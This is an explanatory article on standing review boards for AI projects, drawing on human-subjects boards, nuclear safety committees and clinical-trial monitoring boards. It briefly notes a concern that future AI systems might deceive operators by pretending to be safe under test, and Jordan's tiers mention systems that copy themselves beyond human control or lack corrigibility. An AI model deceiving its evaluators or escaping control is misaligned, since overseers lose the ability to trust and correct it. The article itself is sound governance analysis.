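# Standing boards that review risk in licensed or certified AI projects

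## What a standing review board is and where the idea came from

A standing review board is a permanent group of qualified people, independent of a project, who assess its risks repeatedly during the work and can act on what they find. Universities and hospitals run thousands of them for research on human beings, and nuclear power and genetic engineering have their own versions. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no settled model. Proposals date back to 2004, some AI companies have set up their own boards, and governments have more recently created a few bodies.

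A standing review board is permanent, so its members can compare what the project's managers tell them today with what they heard six months ago. It is also independent, so the people who run the project do not decide its conclusions. It must also be able to act on its findings, which can mean anything from publishing a warning to halting the work.

A standing review board studies one project, or one institution's projects, in depth and over time. An auditor who checks the model or the paperwork once and leaves does a different job, however good the audit. So does a team that tests a finished model in the weeks before release, because it sees one version at one moment and its work ends with a report. A company's board of directors is permanent and powerful, but it answers for the whole business, including profits. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) write in *How to design an AI ethics board*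 that many directors also work part-time and rely on what management chooses to tell them. A regulator writes rules for a whole industry and punishes those who break them, but its work can overlap with a review board's, since it may appoint the board or act on its findings.

The best-known example is the institutional review board, the committee that reviews a study on human subjects before it starts. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, traces the first formal committees to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) before the Second World War, where they reviewed high-risk work such as cancer research. Scandals prompted most of the later development. The crimes of Nazi and Japanese doctors led to the Nuremberg Code. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described a series of medical experiments that had put subjects at undue risk, mostly without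 telling them. Then the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers had followed syphilis in a group of Black men for 40 years with no outside evaluation. In 1991 a federal regulation known as the Common Rule set the procedure for research sponsored by 18 US agencies and departments. It requires a board to have at least five members of varied background, including one from outside the institution, and to exclude people with conflicts of interest. By September 2019 the federal register held 11,913 such boards.

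These boards are *standing* ones because of a provision in the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code. The 2013 version gives the committee the right to monitor a study while it runs. Researchers must report serious adverse events to the committee and may not change their plan without its approval.

### Permission, certificates and powers

A board's power depends partly on the project's legal position. A licensed project needs a public authority's permission to go ahead, and the authority can attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it. A certified project is one that a recognised body has found to meet a standard, whether or not the law requires certification.

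Medical research has rough equivalents of both licensing and certification. An American institution that does federally funded research on people gives the government a Federalwide Assurance, a commitment to follow the Common Rule, and a federal office has to approve the assurance. This approval covers the institution rather than the single study, so it only loosely resembles a project licence. Animal laboratories can seek accreditation from AAALAC International, which checks them against published standards of care. Jordan notes that accreditation seems to calm some public worries, although there are doubts about whether it improves the animals' conditions.

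Advisory power is the right to give advice that the decision-maker may reject, sometimes only if it publishes its reasons. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, for example, advised the company's leadership on AI in 2023. Stop power is the authority to halt or delay a defined action, such as the release of a model or a training run, the long computation in which a model learns. An institutional review board has stop power over a study because the researchers may not begin without its approval. A review board for a licensed AI project can enforce a stop because the licensing authority can revoke the licence, but if the project has only a certificate, the most the board can threaten is the loss of that certificate.

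### Five questions to ask of any board

Groups called "boards" can differ greatly, and five questions cover most of the differences: who appoints and pays the members, who the members are, what they see, when they review, and what they can do. These questions regroup a longer list that Schuett and colleagues drew up for AI companies under the headings of responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Under each heading, they ask how far the options would reduce risk. They write about ethics boards, which are a broader category than review boards because an ethics board might only interpret a company's principles, but nearly all of their reasoning also applies to review boards.

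Schuett and colleagues worry most about appointing the first members, because a bad choice can make the board fail immediately. They lean towards a separate formation committee that has time to choose well. After that, they would let the board pick its own new members. If the company keeps that right, it can gradually change the board's direction without ever overruling it. This is one way capture happens, where an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. They would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for special reasons, and never for the substance of a decision.

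Funding raises the same worry, because a company that pays the board directly can use the payments as leverage. Schuett and colleagues therefore prefer indirect funding. Their example is the trust through which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funded its Oversight Board for content decisions several years ahead. They thought state funding implausible. That is reasonable for a board that a company creates voluntarily, but less obvious for a licensed project, where the authority could charge for review. Jordan lists review fees among the funding models worth studying.

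Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They think senior members matter most on boards that can only advise, because those boards depend on being taken seriously. The relevant expertise is scarce, and the people who have it have other jobs. None of the external boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work. Axon, which makes police equipment, held two official meetings a year with its ethics board, which may be enough to comment on a strategy but not to follow a training run. Filling seats from inside the field eases the shortage but creates the problem of insider-led review, in which the reviewers work for the project or have careers that depend on its field.

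Board members with better access to information tend to be less independent. Members who are company employees know whom to ask and how the company works, but managers can disband their board or mistreat members who object too strongly. Outsiders have more freedom but see only what is public or what the company shares. The company might withhold information, deliver it late, or hide the important page in a long document. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board combine and cross-check several sources of information, and they expect the least biased material to come from internal auditors and outside assurance firms.

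A board can meet at fixed intervals, in response to events, or both. If it can meet only when the company asks, it cannot respond to an emergency. One remedy is to list in advance the events that require a meeting. For AI, the list could include risk thresholds, which are predefined levels of capability or danger that require a stated response when reached.

An external board can sign a contract with the company that makes the board's decisions binding. Schuett and colleagues point out that the board still cannot force the company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override the board, for instance by the same majority that the board itself reached. A board inside a company can hardly bind it at all, but its members can apply pressure in other ways, such as going public or resigning.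 In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board whose decisions bound a company, and those decisions concerned posts on social media.

Schuett and colleagues describe such boards as one more layer of defence, but warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. The board's review would not make up for this if it could manage only a quick sanity check.

Timing matters more for AI than in most fields. Unlike a drug, which stays the same molecule throughout its trial, a model changes during training. Schuett and colleagues cite the concern that dangerous capabilities might emerge as models grow larger, so an assessment made at the start can be out of date by the middle. The company's own staff can also use a new model on internal code and computers well before any customer sees it, and accidents can happen during that use. A test just before release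 comes too late to address these earlier risks. Schuett and colleagues also raise the possibility that future systems might deceive their operators and only pretend to be safe under test, so a good result could be misleading. Reviewers who had followed the project throughout would at least have other evidence to weigh against it.

### The early proposals

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, made the oldest of the proposals in 2004, and it covered dangerous science in general. As Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) describe it in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a law would require scientists to submit any project in a dangerous area to a federal catastrophic risks assessment board, and would forbid the project if the board found that it created an undue risk to human survival. Under that wording, a project that could kill a million people might pass. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not report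 who would sit on the board. Posner thought that dedicated efforts on AI could wait while people gathered more information.

Yampolskiy and Fox applied the idea to AI in their 2012 paper *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They were concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI at roughly human ability or above. They considered work on "narrow" AI, such as software that sorts mail or checks spelling, harmless. But they called it unethical to work on AGI without careful safety design in advance, because such a system could improve itself, outcompete people for basic resources and so drive them extinct.

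They proposed research review boards like those in medicine. AI experts trained in the ethics of advanced AI would read every research proposal and decide whether it was narrow or might lead to AGI. Proposals that might lead to AGI would face measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban. Research on AGI safety measures would be encouraged, as long as its own risks were proportionate to its benefits.

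These boards resemble medical review boards only loosely. A medical board protects the people in a study, who can also decline to take part, while these boards would protect everyone else, without anyone having asked for their consent. Sorting narrow AI from AGI is a bigger problem. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, argued in the same year that no clear division exists between the two and that attempts to establish one had failed. If they are right, the board has no agreed test for its central judgement. Yampolskiy and Fox also have their experts review a proposal before the work begins. Only the word "supervision" suggests any later review, and they do not say who would supervise.

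In 2013, Wilson proposed an international treaty under which a panel of experts would judge whether AGI, or another potentially dangerous line of research, gave grounds for a "reasonable level of concern". If the experts agreed that it did, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. He also proposed ethical oversight organisations for researchers, ways to monitor abuses of dangerous technology, and oversight of scientific publications. Sotala and Yampolskiy judged it possibly the most detailed proposal for regulating AGI up to then. However, the panel would assess whole fields of research and governments would impose any prohibition, so another body would have to review individual projects. A treaty might also come too late. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI plain to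 everyone, after which full AGI might arrive before diplomats could negotiate a treaty.

In 2019 Jordan complained that many people had called for review boards in AI but hardly anyone had designed one. She modeled her own proposed committee on institutional biosafety committees, which review genetic engineering. She deliberately limited its task to judging what kinds of harm a particular project could cause and how likely they are, and left out whether AI research is worthwhile overall. The committee would have at least seven human members, who would supply expertise in designing and programming AI, and one or more of them would come from the community and have no tie to the institution. Jordan specified "human" because she wanted one member to speak "for" AI as its capabilities grew. A named institutional official would take responsibility for the committee, and a federal committee would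 oversee the local ones for the riskiest projects.

What triggers review, and how much of it, depends on the project's risk group. Group 1 poses no threat to the welfare or decision-making of people or animals; a game that adapts to its player belongs here. Group 2 could interfere with them to a limited degree if nobody took precautions in time, and Jordan's examples include diagnostic software that leaves doctors less able to diagnose without it. In group 3 the interference is significant, and developers should work on countermeasures alongside the system itself. Group 4 means irreparable harm with countermeasures still a distant prospect, as with a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control. Jordan then matches the groups to levels of review:

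| Level of review | AI risk group | One of Jordan's examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not stated | Teaching demonstrations on systems with no network connection |
| Notice to the local committee before work starts | 1 | Reverse engineering of an existing system in a course or laboratory |
| Approval by the local committee before work starts | 2 | Early tests of a learning algorithm without human or animal contact |
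| Approval by the local committee and by the human-subjects or animal board, with federal advice | 2 and 3 | Pilot studies of self-correcting algorithms with healthy, monitored volunteers |
| Local and federal review for advice, including advice on containment | 3 | Deployment of a self-replicating system in a loosely controlled network |
| Local and federal review | 3 and 4 | Deployment of a system without corrigibility (openness to human correction) or several independent "kill switches" |

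This scheme is far more usable than anything before it, because a researcher could in most cases find the right row and know what to file. But the power to forbid a project is, oddly, least explicit for the most dangerous ones, since Jordan writes of "approval" for the middle rows and only of "review" for the last two. Most of the examples also involve contact with people, animals or open networks, as one might expect of a scheme with roots in medicine and biology, so training a very capable model inside a company's own data centre does not obviously belong on any particular row.

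### Who would be in charge, and who would get ahead

LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a reference entry on a forum where much of the early debate took place, notes that several authors had called for regulation of AI research without working out the details. One early reader of Yampolskiy and Fox asked who would run these boards and who would make sure that people with so much power deserved it. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves raised the problem of lobbying, since established interest groups would have a financial stake in speeding AGI up or slowing it down, and such groups tend to influence laws.

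The replies only partly settled who should be in charge. Wilson left the finding to experts and the enforcement to states. Jordan called the choice of a lead agency perhaps the most significant design decision. She considered an independent commission, a unit of the White House science office and a part of the Office of Research Integrity, and thought Congress would have to decide. She left open whether the researcher, the institutional official or the board should answer for harm done by approved research. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation but admitted that the most effective approach remained unclear.

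The other complaint was that if one country's boards hold its researchers back, another country will reach AGI first and could gain an immense economic and military advantage. The economist James Miller extended the argument to companies, arguing that the more developers there are, the more each will reason that if it does not take a given risk, somebody else will. Partly for such reasons, the legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments should leave AGI research unregulated and fund safe versions of it instead. He also thought violators would be hard to catch, since people could do AGI research in a garage, while nuclear weapons need heavy infrastructure.

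Yampolskiy and Fox cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up safety rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes between species, and banned certain experiments outright. They say researchers largely kept to the rules for decades, although breaking them could have brought a competitive edge. This is a fair precedent for a profession restraining itself but a weak one for a race between states, because breaking the rules could have brought a scientific lead, not command of a decisive technology. Matthew Scherer gave a better reply to the argument that AI could be built in a garage, beyond the reach of regulators. According to LessWrong, he argued in 2015 that it might be possible to regulate AI because governments and large corporations were doing more and more of the work. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise thought that cutting-edge research tends to need investments large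 enough for outsiders to notice.

Sotala and Yampolskiy answered the objection about an AGI arms race by arguing that the race was itself a reason to seek common rules, since it seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They pointed out that states had already brought many technologies under international regulation. But they also accepted that a single nation's refusal might lead to catastrophe, and that rules fail if developers privately regard them as a nuisance. A board that oversees one project in one country cannot answer that part of the objection, because its members can slow only that project.

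## Nuclear safety committees: advice that cannot be quietly ignored

Nuclear power stations in the United States and Britain need a state licence to be built or run, and both countries also have permanent safety committees for this work. The American committee advises the authority that grants the licences, while British committees advise the companies that hold them. None of these committees can stop a project, but their advice is hard to ignore quietly because the rules send it, or the reasons for rejecting it, to someone other than the person who rejected it.

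### The committee beside the American regulator

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives a second opinion on reactor safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Under federal atomic energy law (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*), the commissioners appoint up to 15 members for four-year terms. The members elect their chairman and receive a daily fee plus expenses. The law doesn't limit reappointment, but the NRC says members normally serve no more than three terms.

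The committee reports directly to the commissioners, not to the agency's staff, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page. But the NRC still picks and pays the people who advise it. In a 2024 draft of the committee's charter, the NRC estimated the annual cost at $6 million and 27.1 staff years. This arrangement is less troubling than a company paying its own reviewers, because the NRC does not profit from reactors, but an agency can also want a project to succeed.

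Members' fields include nuclear engineering, risk assessment, severe accidents, materials science and digital control systems. In the Federal Register's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026), the NRC advertised one vacancy for someone who knew about new coolants (gas, liquid metals and molten salts), new fuels and how materials behave at high temperature. The successful candidate must be a US citizen, pass a security check and work for the committee about 100 days a year.

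People who know this much about reactors have often worked for the companies that build or run them. Greg Halnon, the chairman in 2026, has more than 40 years' experience in the nuclear and utility industries. The NRC therefore accepts candidates with financial interests in the industry, but it may make them sell securities or give up contracts and grants before they join.

The NRC's *Bylaws* (2026) for the committee bar members from reviewing their own outside work. A member with a conflict may ask factual questions and offer technical insights during a review, but may not praise or criticise the work, suggest changes to the committee's report or vote on the report. The report should name anyone who stood aside. These rules are strict, but the committee's chairman can waive them for a member in writing after consulting the NRC's lawyers, and the NRC's chairman can waive them for the committee's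 chairman. The bylaws do not require anyone to publish a waiver.

The committee must review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor or testing reactor. Under the U.S. Code, it reviews other research reactors, medical reactors and amendments to existing permits only if the commissioners refer them.

The committee reviews an application while the NRC's staff examine it and write a safety evaluation. First, a subcommittee gathers and organises the information. Two members are enough for a quorum. The subcommittee generally meets in public, but it can meet the staff in closed session to discuss work they have not yet decided on. It then recommends whether the full committee should write a letter, and helps prepare a draft.

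The staff and the applicant may check the draft letter for trade secrets and factual mistakes, but the bylaws forbid using this check to collect their opinions on the letter's substance. The full committee, which normally meets every month except January and August, debates and finishes the letter in public. Major decisions need a majority of all current members, not just of those present. A dissenter can attach comments, which other members can endorse. The letter then goes to the commissioners or the agency's top manager. A report on a licence application becomes part of the application's public record, except for any classified material.

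A recent case concerned four gas-cooled reactors that Long Mott Energy wants to build in Texas to supply a Dow chemical plant. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026) records that the committee reported to the commissioners on the design's unusual features on 16 October 2026. The staff finished their own, much broader evaluation the same month and recommended that the commissioners make the safety findings needed for a permit.

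The committee has less control over its agenda than over its letters. A federal officer designated by the NRC's chairman or a delegate must approve and attend every meeting, and must keep discussions within the scope of the law, executive directives and the Commission's guidance. The committee cannot lawfully meet without this officer, so an agency that wanted to avoid an awkward letter could try to keep its subject off the agenda. A member who thinks the committee has left a safety concern unaddressed may write to the commissioners personally, but may not use the committee's resources to prepare the technical content.

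### The Fermi reactor, 1956

The requirement to publish the committee's advice goes back to a letter that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), tried to keep private. The AEC was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. It had set up the committee on its own authority in 1953, so it could decide who saw that advice.

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The reactor would be cooled by liquid sodium and, as a fast breeder, would produce more fuel than it consumed. Engineers had little experience with such reactors. Part of the core of EBR-I, the government's experimental breeder in Idaho, had melted during a test two months earlier.

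The committee reported to the AEC on 6 June that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It did not call the reactor unsafe, but it called for more experiments, particularly to learn more about what would happen if the fuel melted.

The AEC did not publish the letter. That summer Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, told Congress about the committee's doubts, and Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked for a copy. The AEC offered him one on condition that he keep it confidential, and he refused. The AEC granted the construction permit on 4 August, over Murray's dissent.

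The AEC argued that a construction permit allowed the company only to build, and that the company would have to resolve the open safety questions before it could get a licence to operate. If the answers turned out badly, the AEC reasoned, the company would lose its money but nobody would be hurt. Labour unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit and won in the federal appeals court in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in 1961. Justice William Douglas dissented. He thought the safety questions should be settled before construction, because once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would favour the company over the public.

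Congress had already responded in September 1957, in the same law that limited the industry's liability for nuclear accidents. The law made the committee a permanent statutory body and required it to review applications for power and testing reactors. It also required public hearings on these applications and publication of the committee's reports. The AEC could still overrule the committee, but the public could now read its advice.

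In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium in the finished Fermi reactor and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident seems to vindicate the committee only in part. The committee had asked for better evidence about melting fuel, but it had not predicted this fault, which came from a plate the builders added late in the project as a safety feature. The reactor also shut down without harming the public, as the AEC had said a properly licensed plant would. The dispute is much better evidence for publishing expert advice than for giving the experts a veto.

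### The committee inside the British operator

In Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites and attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence. Licence Condition 13 requires the operator to establish at least one nuclear safety committee. Breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence, so an operator cannot disband its committee when relations deteriorate.

The operator appoints at least seven members, at least one of whom must be independent of its operations. Each meeting needs at least five members, including one independent, so it can consist of one outsider and four of the operator's own people. The operator must send ONR each member's name, qualifications, current posts and relevant experience, and must remove anyone whose appointment ONR does not accept. Together, the members must have enough experience to give authoritative advice and, as far as practicable,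 independent advice.

Four kinds of business go to the committee:

- matters that any of the licence conditions require the operator to refer;
- arrangements and documents under the conditions that ONR specifies, along with later changes to them;
- anything on the site that affects safety, on or off the site, and that ONR specifies;
- whatever else the operator thinks the committee should consider.

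ONR approves the committee's terms of reference, and the operator may not change them without its consent. This makes the committee harder to capture, because the operator cannot quietly narrow its job after a disagreement. The committee may give advice only at a properly constituted meeting. For urgent proposals the operator can use a faster procedure, but only one that the committee has considered and ONR has approved in advance.

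Within 14 days of a meeting, the operator must send ONR a full and accurate record of the discussion and any advice. ONR can also demand the papers that members saw. If the operator intends to reject any of the advice, even in part, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

Because the operator must notify ONR when it intends to reject advice, ONR should hear about the disagreement before the operator acts on it. Unlike the committee, ONR can then ask questions, withhold its agreement to the next stage of the work or, under Licence Condition 31, order the operator to shut down a plant or process. Writing down the reasons is little burden for an operator with good technical grounds for rejecting the advice, but an operator that objects only to the expense has to explain that to an inspector.

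### Outside or inside

The British committee can influence a project much earlier. It can see a proposal while the operator's engineers are still working on it and changes are cheap, and it continues to deal with the site through years of operation. The American committee gets involved when a company applies for permission, after the company has settled on a design and has investors waiting. But the American committee's members do not work for the applicant, and their letters are public. British committees report to ONR, and Licence Condition 13 does not require anyone to publish their advice.

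Each arrangement therefore depends on a different audience. Publicity works in the American system because Congress, local opponents and the press can use a critical letter against the commissioners. The British system depends entirely on ONR reading the records and being willing to act. If ONR were captured by the industry, the British committee would have no one else to appeal to. The public would know more if this happened to the American regulator, although it might not be able to do much about it.

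Both can also fail without anyone rejecting advice, if the committee has learned not to give advice that managers or commissioners would reject. A count of formal rejections would not detect this. The British records and the American practice of drafting letters in public are more likely to reveal it, because both can show objections that members raised and later dropped.

### Too slow, and a duplicate of the staff?

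The main complaint about the American committee is that it repeats work the NRC's staff have already done, which takes extra time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which campaigns for advanced reactors, urged the committee to merge overlapping subcommittee and full-committee meetings and to reserve review dates in advance. The Alliance also wanted the commissioners to direct the committee towards novel issues that matter for safety. An organisation could support all of these proposals to speed up the committee's work and still think the committee useful.

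President Donald Trump went further in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also required the agency to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum, and to limit the committee's licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues (White House, 2025).

The statutory minimum is debatable. Under the statute, the committee "shall advise" on the hazards of "proposed or existing" reactors. The bylaws of March 2026 direct it to concentrate on proposed reactors and proposed safety standards, and to take up existing ones only when the commissioners ask. The word "or" may permit that reading, but the statute treats both kinds of reactor alike. An older NRC description of the committee's role also let it take up some safety questions on its own initiative.

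In November 2026 the NRC moved to write the narrower role into its regulations. Until then, every application to renew a reactor's licence had gone to the committee under the rule in the eCFR's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the new rule ends this practice and drops the provision for referring amendments to permits and licences. The rule also ends the committee's three-yearly review of the agency's safety research. The commissioners can still request a particular review. The rule is due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026.

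The new rule also deletes a smaller provision, under which the committee could recommend that the commissioners start writing a rule and could expect a response within 90 days. This deletion may matter more than its size suggests, because the provision was the nearest American equivalent of the British duty to explain a rejection.

The NRC expects the changes to save $16.1 million in total, or between $354,018 and $390,058 a year depending on the discount rate. The annual saving is about 6% of the committee's estimated running costs, so the main argument for the changes has to be speed and focus. In a statement carried by Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the reform directed the committee's expertise to where it mattered most and would help the agency make timely decisions. Halnon also supported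 the rule, saying it reflected the committee's mission.

The House of Representatives also passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act that month (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). The bill would put the executive order's limits on the committee into law, so a later president could not undo them by signing another order. The Senate had not acted on it by mid-November.

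Defenders of the committee can answer the charge that it duplicates staff work with a case from 2020. NRC staff had already spent three years on NuScale's small reactor design when the committee raised a problem with its emergency cooling. Boron in the cooling water helps control the chain reaction, but when the water boils, the boron stays behind. The steam could then condense into water with too little boron, flow back into the core and restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design. A second group of experts is worth having because it may notice what the first missed, though one case doesn't show how often a second review is worth the effort.

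They can also point out that the staff are in a weaker position than before. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. An independent committee that repeats the staff's work is easier to give up when the staff have the time and experience to do it well.

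In *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member*, Marissa Bailey (2026), who runs the committee's office, warned the commissioners that three of the committee's nine members would finish their terms in mid-2027. One of them, who was not seeking another term, was the only member whose main expertise was in advanced reactor fuels and high-temperature materials. Bailey asked to start recruiting more than a year ahead because filling a seat can take up to a year. She expected work on new reactors to increase. The new minimum of seven members would let the committee shrink further as more unfamiliar designs arrive.

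Concentrating scarce experts on novel designs is sensible, and the committee's report on Long Mott suggests that it still does this work. From February 2027, however, the committee will see licence renewals for older plants only if the commissioners choose to send them, though the NRC's staff still review them. A standing board's long memory should be most useful for these renewals, which can add 20 years to the life of a reactor whose parts have been ageing for decades.

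### What does not carry over to AI

A nuclear committee can compare a design with mature engineering standards. The NRC listed knowledge of international codes and industrial standards among the qualifications for its 2026 vacancy, and its staff evaluated the Long Mott application against detailed requirements. AI has far fewer settled standards, so members of an AI board would more often have to rely on their own judgement, which a company could more easily dispute. The Fermi committee faced some of the same difficulty, since fast breeders were new in 1956, and it responded by telling the AEC what evidence was missing. An AI board could do that too, but Douglas's objection would be stronger, because a company can spend an enormous sum on a training run before anyone has supplied the evidence.

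Nuclear projects also move slowly enough for a committee that meets ten times a year to keep up. A company spends years designing and building a reactor, and even the executive order's accelerated timetable gives the regulator 18 months. An AI company can train and release several models in the time the NRC may need to replace one committee member. Britain's procedure for urgent proposals would be more useful to an AI board than the American meeting schedule, provided that the company could not declare everything urgent.

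Reactor engineers work from a list of known accidents, such as a loss of coolant, a loss of power or a failure of the control rods. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made that list longer and more detailed. A committee can check how a new design copes with each event. AI companies have begun to write safety cases, but they have no comparable list to work from, and a new model may have abilities that its developers did not anticipate. An AI board would have to compile much of the list itself as it worked, partly from incidents that companies would rather not report.

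## Data monitoring boards in clinical trials: reviewing a project while it runs

A data and safety monitoring board is a small independent group that reviews a medical trial's results while patients are still taking the treatment. The investigators (the doctors running the trial) and the sponsor (the company or public agency responsible for it) normally wait until the end to see how the treatment groups compare. The board sees the comparison while the trial runs, and after each review it recommends that the sponsor continue the trial, change it or stop it. The ethics boards that approve trials also monitor them, but generally don't see results by treatment group.

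Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health formally proposed these boards in 1967. They thought someone had to watch the results to keep patients safe, and they doubted that the people who had designed a trial could be fully objective about it. Drug companies took up the idea mainly from the 1990s.

A company needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug on people, and the FDA can suspend the trial, so a drug trial is a licensed project. FDA regulations require a data monitoring board only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, although some public agencies require boards for trials they fund. The FDA's current advice to sponsors is in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The agency has drafted a replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but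 still listed it as not in effect in July 2026.

### Who sits on the board

A board can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician who knows how to analyse a trial before it has finished. The board for an unusually risky trial may need an ethicist. Some boards also include a person who has the disease, or a close relative of one, provided that this member is not taking part in the trial.

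The sponsor generally chooses and pays the members. The FDA admits that boards are therefore "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" and treats independence as a matter of degree. It recommends that members have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor, and the 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. Doctors who enrol patients should not serve, because knowing the early trend could change whom they recruit. People with well-known strong views on the treatment are also poor candidates. If a member has a minor conflict that the sponsor thinks acceptable, the sponsor should tell the rest of the board.

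The sponsor applies these rules to members it has picked itself, and no regulator has to accept those members, whereas the Office for Nuclear Regulation must accept the members of a British nuclear committee. But the FDA warns that defining independence too narrowly would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have usually worked with somebody in the field. Keeping the results secret from the sponsor is probably the better protection, because a sponsor that doesn't know how its drug is doing has little to lobby the board about.

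### One review cycle

The cycle starts with a charter. Either the sponsor or the board drafts it, and the other accepts it. The charter lists the planned meetings, the data members will receive, who may attend each part of a meeting and what the board may recommend. Under the FDA draft, the charter should be in place before anyone analyses results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The FDA can ask to see it.

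Before each meeting, a statistician who is not a board member combines the patients' results with the confidential list of who received which treatment. The statistician prepares an open report, with overall figures such as recruitment and dropouts, and a closed report that compares the treatment groups. The FDA prefers that this statistician come from outside the sponsor. A statistician who knew the results and also attended the sponsor's planning meetings might reveal the results through a facial expression. However, an outsider knows the trial less well and may miss problems in the data.

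Boards typically meet once or twice a year, according to the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023), a course on monitoring trials. Representatives of the sponsor and the investigators can attend the open session, where they answer questions and pass on news from related trials. They then leave, and the board discusses the closed report with the statistician.

Board members look for differences between the trial's groups that no single case would reveal. The FDA gives the example of heart attacks in a trial of a diabetes drug. Diabetics have more heart attacks than other people, so one attack is no evidence against the drug, but a higher rate in the group taking it than in the other group might be. The printed report may call the groups A and B so that a lost copy doesn't reveal which group took the drug. But the FDA recommends that members know which group is which, because otherwise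 they can't weigh the drug's harms against its benefits.

Boards most often recommend that the trial continue unchanged, and the report to the sponsor may then be a single sentence. A board can also recommend lowering the dose, excluding patients who seem at special risk, having the investigators warn participants, or suspending enrolment until it has resolved a doubt. If it recommends a change, it should explain why while disclosing as little of the data as possible, because the trial may have to continue and the sponsor could bias it by acting on what it had learned.

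The board only advises, and the sponsor makes the final decision. Sponsors almost always accept the advice, according to the University of Washington course. A sponsor that rejects a safety warning may still have to report the board's finding to the FDA, because regulations require it to investigate whether the finding amounts to a reportable serious drug reaction. The FDA also asks sponsors to pass on all safety recommendations, including those about less serious harms, but this request isn't binding, unlike the British nuclear rule on rejected advice.

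### Why the stopping rules come first

Statisticians commonly call a result significant at the 5% level if a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large in no more than 5% of trials. This threshold works for a single analysis at the end. If a board analyses the data several times and stops the trial at the first significant result, it will approve more than 5% of useless treatments, because each analysis is another opportunity for a large difference to arise by chance.

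In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson showed that ten looks at a trial's accumulating data raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%. With 20 evenly spaced looks the rate is about 25%, and someone who kept collecting and testing data for ever would eventually get a false alarm. McPherson also argued that researchers should fix the number and timing of the looks in the trial's plan, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts.

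One solution is to use the same stricter threshold at every look. For five looks, Stuart Pocock's rule of 1977 sets it at 1.58%. But a trial that runs to its planned end with a p-value of 3% then counts as a failure, although the same result would have been a success if nobody had looked early. Many doctors find that hard to accept, and Pocock later recommended against the rule.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the threshold start extremely strict and relax over time. Their rule uses the z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much such differences vary by chance. The table gives the limits for five evenly spaced looks, from the University of Washington course, and the equivalent significance levels, from the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

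| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far if every test uses the 5% level | O'Brien-Fleming limit (z-score) | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.562 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 3.226 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.634 | 0.85% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.281 | 2.28% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 2.040 | 4.17% |

Each limit is 4.562 divided by the square root of the look's number, so the fourth is half the first. The square root arises because the O'Brien-Fleming rule requires the total difference between the groups, added up over all patients so far, to reach the same size at every look. A trial can therefore stop after a fifth of its patients only if the treatment already has as large a lead as it would need at the end. All five looks together produce a false alarm in 5% of trials of a useless drug, and the final test is only slightly stricter than it would be without the early looks.

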